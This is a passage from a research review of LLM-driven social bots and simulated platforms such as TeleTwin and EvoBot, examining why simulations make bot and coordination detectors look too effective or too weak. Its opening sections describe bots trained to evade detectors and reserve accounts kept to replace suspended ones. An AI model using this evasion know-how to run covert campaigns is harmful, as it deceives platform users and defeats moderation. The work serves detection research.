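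EvoBot avoided this problem because it had no message to promote. It only had to sound like a plausible user with a given profile, while a campaign bot must also keep returning to the same claim. EvoBot's F1 therefore measures how well a language model can blend in when it has no other task.

In *Socialbots on Fire*, Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2021) trained a simulated bot to gain influence and avoid removal, two aims they describe as usually in conflict. A bot needs followers to spread anything, but the activity that attracts them also gives the detector more evidence. A removed bot loses its followers and may expose related accounts. The detector was a fixed random forest with an F1 of about 0.9 that used simple counts and ratios of the bot's actions. On real networks, the trained bot gained up to 18% more influence than bots with simpler strategies and was up to 40% better at staying undetected.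 Because the comparison bots also faced removal, these figures don't measure how much influence the trained bot gave up to hide.

Attackers also need spare accounts. In the five-day experiment, each campaign started with five of its 20 bots active and kept the other 15 in reserve to replace accounts that the detector suspended.

Learning to evade a detector also requires information about its decisions. EvoBot trained on thousands of the detector's scores, which a real platform would keep secret. An outside operator mostly learns whether an account has been suspended, and may lose accounts in the process. So EvoBot probably improved faster than a real operator's bots could.

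### What a new detector costs the platform

A platform has to find labelled examples before it can retrain a detector. Feng and colleagues needed 1,000 labelled accounts for their language-model detector, compared with about 8,000 for older detectors on TwiBot-20 and 700,000 on TwiBot-22. But language models cost more to run. Even 1,000 examples may be more than a platform can find for a new campaign, which could have only a few hundred accounts.

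Researchers know for certain which simulated accounts are bots, and producing this labeled data takes little computing. Kong and colleagues trained EvoBot and its detector on each community in about ten hours, using eight consumer graphics cards. The weak results on outside datasets suggest that simulated examples can't yet replace real ones from the campaign a platform faces.

The five-day experiment compared ways of getting those examples. The researchers retrained each detector daily on accounts from earlier days and tested it on the current day's. The detectors started from TwiBot-20, and the changes are relative to a detector that never retrained:

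- With true labels, F1 rose by up to 17.4%.
- With the detector's own confident predictions as labels, the effect ranged from a gain of 2.9% to a loss of 6.8%, because a detector that trains on its own mistakes can reinforce them.
- With participants' reports of suspected bots as labels, F1 rose by up to 20%, though on some early days it fell.

Retraining on reports sometimes worked better than retraining on true labels because the true-label version used only accounts that the detector had already classified correctly. The detector therefore couldn't learn from the bots it had missed. A platform with a full set of true labels would probably do better.

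The paper concludes that user reports can replace ground truth, but its method still requires some ground truth. It weights each participant's reports by how accurately that person had identified bots, which the researchers could calculate only because they knew which accounts were bots. A platform would have to estimate those weights by investigating a sample of reported accounts. It would still be short of examples, because participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots. A detector may have had the most to learn from those 38, because nobody had noticed them.

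## How an artificial background changes the test

A coordination detector's results depend on how varied the background is. Antonakaki and Ioannidis examined this with TeleTwin, their simulation of Telegram. Their best detector had separated loud campaigns from real channels almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing in TeleTwin.

### How TeleTwin works

Each agent in TeleTwin is a channel rather than a person, because Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers who mostly just read. Of the 120 channels, 20 belong to governments or state-affiliated media, mostly Russian. The program replays their real messages at the original times to bring outside news into the simulation. Qwen2.5-72B, an open language model, runs the other 100 channels.

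Each agent imitates one real channel, using only what that channel published from March to May 2025. The model receives the channel's title, its description and eight of its posts as examples of style. The program uses data from the same three months to calculate how often the channel posted, at what hours, and how much it forwarded from other channels.

One simulated hour goes as follows:

1. The program publishes the real messages of the 20 state-affiliated channels for that hour.
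2. It calculates how many messages to expect from each agent. This number is λ = r × a × p, where r is the channel's messages per active day, a is the share of days on which it was active, and p is the share of its messages that it published at that time of day.
3. It opens a random number of sessions for the agent, with an average of 1.25 × λ / 1.9. A session produces about 1.9 messages, and the factor of 1.25 is a correction from earlier trials.
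4. In each session, the model reads a feed from the past six hours and chooses what to write and what to forward.
5. Other agents can see the new messages from the next hour onwards.

For example, a channel might publish 40 messages on an active day, be active on 90% of days and publish 10% of its messages between 6 and 7 p.m. The program then calculates an expected 3.6 messages for that hour and opens 2.4 sessions on average.

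Antonakaki and Ioannidis took these rates from data because the agents didn't follow rates stated in their prompts. In early trials, small changes in wording moved the share of forwarded messages between 2% and 24%, while the real share was about 10%. The program now sets how many messages a session should forward, and the model chooses only which ones.

The agents also wrote too much about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. In one trial, 52% of their messages were about these conflicts, compared with 19% of the real channels' messages. Choosing style examples that matched each channel's usual mix of topics reduced the agents' share to 40%. Stating the channel's usual share in the prompt didn't reduce it further.

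### How closely it matched the real channels

Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared the agents with the same 100 real channels from June to August 2025, a period they had not used to build the agents. That period included the war between Iran and Israel that began on 13 June. The agents' prompts contained no news that a war had started and no instruction to post more.

For comparison, they also built two simple simulations without a language model, which reuse each channel's old posts. The table includes the better one, in which channels post more whenever the state-affiliated channels do.

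| Measure | TeleTwin | Simple simulation | Real channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real daily posts about the conflict | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Posts about the conflict on 13 June, relative to the week before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | 10.6 times |
| Share of messages about the conflict | 52% | 22% | 27% |
| Share of forwarded messages that four or more channels forwarded | 3.2% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
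| AUC of a classifier that separates simulated from real posts | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

The correlation of 0.86 means the agents' interest in the conflict rose and fell at about the right times, but it doesn't measure the size of the changes, which were much too small. On 13 June the agents published about half as many posts about the conflict as the real channels did. Since their volume had grown only 2.2-fold, they must have been publishing about 2.4 times as many as the real channels in the week before. Reaching the same peak from a realistic starting level would have been about a fivefold increase.

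TeleTwin also has too many forwarding links, 1,484 compared with 679 among the real channels. Its overlap with the real links, measured by the Jaccard coefficient, is only 0.22, while the simple simulation scores 0.43. But these figures imply that TeleTwin reproduced more of the real links, about 390 compared with about 340. It scores lower because it adds about 1,100 links that the real channels don't have. Its agents forward whatever looks important, whereas real channels tend to forward from regular sources.

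A classifier can easily recognise the agents' writing, with an AUC of 0.96. Changes in the news explain part of this, since the classifier also distinguished the channels' new posts from real posts they had made in earlier months, with an AUC of 0.65. The rest probably reflects the agents' style and narrow choice of subjects.

Other models have the same problem with style. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. A trained classifier could tell these from human replies with at least 85% accuracy, which fell to between 70% and 80% after the researchers tuned the models to sound more human. Toxicity and emotional tone were among the most reliable clues. Most of the models were small, so newer ones may write more convincingly, although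 the one large model tested was no more human-like than the small ones.

The figures in the table come from a single run of TeleTwin's first version. The detection tests used the revised version with the better-matched style examples. Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared this version with real data only for 1 to 24 June. In that period, its increase on the first day of the war was 3.0-fold, and 55% of its messages were about the conflict, compared with 38% of the real ones.

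### Why detection failed in the simulation

For the main detection test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis added ten campaign channels to TeleTwin for a week. These channels posted the same paraphrased messages as a loud campaign in the tests among real channels. In the isolated version, no organic agent could see the posts.

In two runs with an artificial background, the detector that looks for similar meaning had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.58, compared with 1.00 among real channels. Its average precision was 0.10 and 0.09, while a random ranking would score about 0.08. Across all the campaigns tested in TeleTwin, catching eight of a campaign's ten members meant wrongly flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 organic channels, so only about one in ten flagged channels would belong to the campaign.

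Two things had changed from the earlier tests: the campaign channels published more cover posts, and the background channels were simulated.

In TeleTwin, each campaign channel posted as often as the channel it imitated, averaging 45.5 cover posts a day, compared with ten in the earlier tests. The campaign's four daily posts therefore fell from 29% of its output to 8%.

The extra cover posts make the campaign harder to find, but they can't explain most of the drop. If only the campaign posts match each other, a channel's expected score falls from 1.43 to 0.40. The quiet campaigns planted among real channels had a similar expected score, and the detector's AUC on them was still around 0.9. The cover posts alone would probably have lowered the AUC to about the same level.

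**A uniform background.** The organic agents in TeleTwin had a median coordination score of 6.1, over 40 times the 0.14 of the real channels they imitated. A tenth of the agents scored above 22.9. The loud campaign with only ten cover posts a day had an expected score of 1.43, so even it would have looked less coordinated than a typical organic agent.

A score of 6.1 averages about 1.2 for each of a channel's five strongest links. If two linked channels are equally busy, each post in one has an average of 1.2 posts with nearly the same meaning in the other within six hours. A score of 0.14 corresponds to one such match for every 36 posts.

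The agents' narrow interests explain some of this similarity. If channels write about the conflict twice as often, the number of pairs in which both posts are about it rises fourfold. The remaining factor of about ten probably comes from one model writing about the same news in much the same words.

The AUC was about 0.6, so the campaign channels' cover posts must also have matched many posts in other channels. If the only matches had been among campaign posts, the campaign channels would have scored far below most organic agents, and the AUC would have been close to 0. The detector was mainly measuring how much a channel's news coverage resembled that of other channels.

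Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that they changed the background and the rate of cover posts at the same time. They could separate the two effects by planting a campaign with 45.5 cover posts a day among the real channels and running one with ten a day in TeleTwin.

Language-model agents also lack variety in other simulations. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variation in agents' behaviour found less of it than among people. TeleTwin's 40-fold difference applies to one model and one way of measuring similarity, but errors in the same direction are probably common.

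Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real platforms could become more uniform too, as more people write posts with language models. TeleTwin probably exaggerates that risk, because all its agents use the same model and read much the same news, whereas people use different models and ask them for different things.

### Bystanders who repeat the campaign's message

In the embedded version of the test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis let five organic agents see each campaign channel's posts. These agents rarely forwarded the posts, but some wrote their own posts restating the campaign's claims within a day. In the two runs with paraphrased messages, 15 organic channels published 46 such posts in one run and 31 in the other. No organic channel did so in the isolated version, so seeing the campaign almost certainly caused the restatements.

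Another campaign spread vague rumours, with each channel using its own voice. Organic channels restated these rumours 50 and 24 times. This result is less certain because there was no isolated version for comparison. A vague rumour, such as that an aid corridor will open, can resemble ordinary news, so some of the apparent restatements may be coincidences.

A detector that compares meaning can easily mistake an organic channel that repeats a claim for a member of the campaign. In each run with paraphrased messages, at the threshold that caught eight of the ten campaign channels, the detector flagged 11 of the 15 organic channels that repeated the claim. It also flagged about half of the 105 organic channels that had not repeated it. Repeating the claim seems to have increased a channel's risk of being flagged, but the uniform background caused most of the false alarms.

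On a real platform, where fewer organic channels resemble each other, people who repeat a campaign's claims could make up a larger share of the false alarms. Tests with recorded channels leave out these errors, because the people behind those channels never saw the campaign. A detector would need other evidence, such as which accounts made the claim first, to tell a campaign's accounts from those of people it has persuaded. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest using an account's history, its changing position in the network and the direction of influence.

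### Bots that resemble neither real bots nor people

Simulated bots can also be unrealistic in ways that make them too easy to find. Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, generated 45,745 accounts that discussed a fictional song contest on a simulated X. A fixed rule determined whom each account interacted with, and GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the posts. Ng and Carley then compared these accounts with real bots and people, using statistics from about 200 million X users.

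| Average per post | Generated bots | Real bots | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Mentions of other accounts | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Abusive words | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Negative words | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Positive words | 0.003 | 2.88 | 3.10 |

The generated bots used about twice as many first-person pronouns and almost four times as many hashtags as people. They mentioned other accounts less, wrote in simpler language and used almost no emotional words. On every measure in the table, real bots were much closer to people than the generated bots were. A classifier trained to separate these generated bots from people could do very well by counting emotional words, but that method would be of little use against the real bots.

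Some of the differences come from the experiment itself. The model was instructed to include hashtags, and posts about a song contest naturally differ from posts on X in general. The count of positive words is also suspiciously low, since many of the accounts were supposed to be fans of a singer. More detailed instructions brought several measures closer to the real values, but positive words rose to no more than 0.53 per post.

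Ng and Carley also tested the accounts with Tiny-BotBuster, an existing account classifier that had not been trained on them. The average score was 0.36 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (bot), with a standard deviation of 0.43. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 0.48, so most scores must have been close to 0 or 1. The classifier seems to have classified most of the bots as human, despite their unusual language. As in the tests of adapted bots, a fixed detector can miss a difference that a retrained one would find easily.

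The generated accounts formed star-shaped clusters, which resembled a real bot's network more than the intertwined network around a real person. They also had far fewer links by the published measure, 0.000001 compared with 0.15 for real bots and 0.16 for people. But this measure appears to be the share of possible links that exist, which shrinks as a network grows, so the simulation's size may explain some of the difference. Allowing accounts to interact with community leaders and strangers made the network look more realistic, though its measurements still differed from those of real networks.

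### Right totals, wrong structure

A simulation can match a platform's overall activity and still have the wrong network. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, simulated a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. They ran the simulation 30 times and compared it with 30 separate months of real data. The number of users was about right, at 610 per month compared with 591, but the networks differed:

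| Measure | Simulation | Real forum |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Share of possible links that exist | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Share of main network that belongs to its dense core | 19.6% | 5.1% |
| Share of links that involve repeated contact | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Share of all links held by the best-connected 1% of users | 7.2% | 20.3% |

These errors could make a swarm harder or easier to detect. If the simulated organic users form more clusters than real users do, the swarm's cluster is harder to spot. But if they seldom interact with the same person twice, a swarm whose members keep supporting each other stands out more than it would on the real forum. Tomašević and colleagues link some of the mismatches to their agents' lack of memory, which would explain why the agents seldom return to the same people. The researchers didn't test any detectors, so the size of either effect is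 unknown.

### Errors that make detection look too easy or too hard

The direction of the error depends on what the detector measures. These are the likely effects of the differences found so far:

| How the test differs from a real platform | Detection probably looks | Detectors most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded people never reply to the bots | too easy | network classifiers |
| Recorded accounts never repeat the campaign's claims | too easy | coordination detectors that compare content |
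| Generated bots have a style that real bots lack | too easy | text classifiers trained on those bots |
| Organic agents seldom interact repeatedly | too easy | coordination detectors that use replies |
| Bots make up half the accounts | too easy | any detector judged by its precision |
| Organic agents write about the same news in the same way | too hard | coordination detectors that compare content |
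| Organic agents all forward the same messages | too hard | coordination detectors that use forwards |
| One language model writes for both bots and bystanders | too hard | detectors of machine-written text |

We can't expect these errors to cancel out, even within one study. TeleTwin would be a poor place to test a detector of machine-written text, since it would flag nearly every channel. The same detector could look excellent on campaign channels planted among real ones, because the model's writing is easy to recognise.

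### What a simulation study should publish

Many studies offer little evidence that their simulations are realistic. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies and found that the studies often relied on whether the results looked plausible. They propose requiring researchers, at a minimum, to check the behaviour that matters for the study's purpose, compare it with data from people, and report results from several runs.

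For a detection study, a simulation needs to be realistic in the behaviour the detector uses. Realistic totals are not enough, as the simulated forum shows. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found a similar problem in a simulated game, where agents matched some group results but followed different decision rules from people. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) add in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* that researchers should measure realism in the setting to which they fitted the simulation. For instance, a test on English posts about technology would provide little evidence that a simulation of Russian war channels is realistic.

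The problems in TeleTwin and the other simulations suggest publishing the following checks:

- **Detector scores without a campaign.** Researchers should run the detector on the organic accounts alone, in the simulation and in real data, and publish both sets of scores. This check revealed the 40-fold difference in TeleTwin.
- **Variety of the background.** Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend reporting how often agents write about the main topic, how widely messages spread, how similar organic posts are, and how easily a classifier separates simulated from real posts. The last figure needs a reference point, such as the 0.65 that real posts from earlier months scored.
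- **Network structure.** Besides the number of links, a study should report clustering, repeated contact and the share of links that run from organic accounts to bots.
- **Control accounts.** Some planted accounts should publish only cover posts, a control that the Telegram tests lacked.
- **Repeated runs and other models.** A result from one run of one model may depend on small details of the set-up.

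Changing only the format of a prompt can greatly alter how some models behave. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. They gave the agents the same character description as either plain prose or a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, the change of format lowered the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference was about one point, so researchers testing only that model would have missed the problem.

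Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network and found that showing agents ten posts instead of five made them interact slightly more with others who shared their views. A change like that could also make organic accounts look more or less alike to a coordination detector.

They propose that researchers publish an audit card with each simulation. The card states the claim, the changes the researchers will try, and what results would show that the claim still holds. It then reports the results and the conditions under which the claim holds. For TeleTwin, the claim might be that a detector that looks for messages with similar meanings can't find a paraphrased campaign among simulated channels. Researchers could repeat the test with agents that run on several models and read more varied news. If the detector then found the campaign, the claim would apply only to backgrounds as uniform as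 TeleTwin's.
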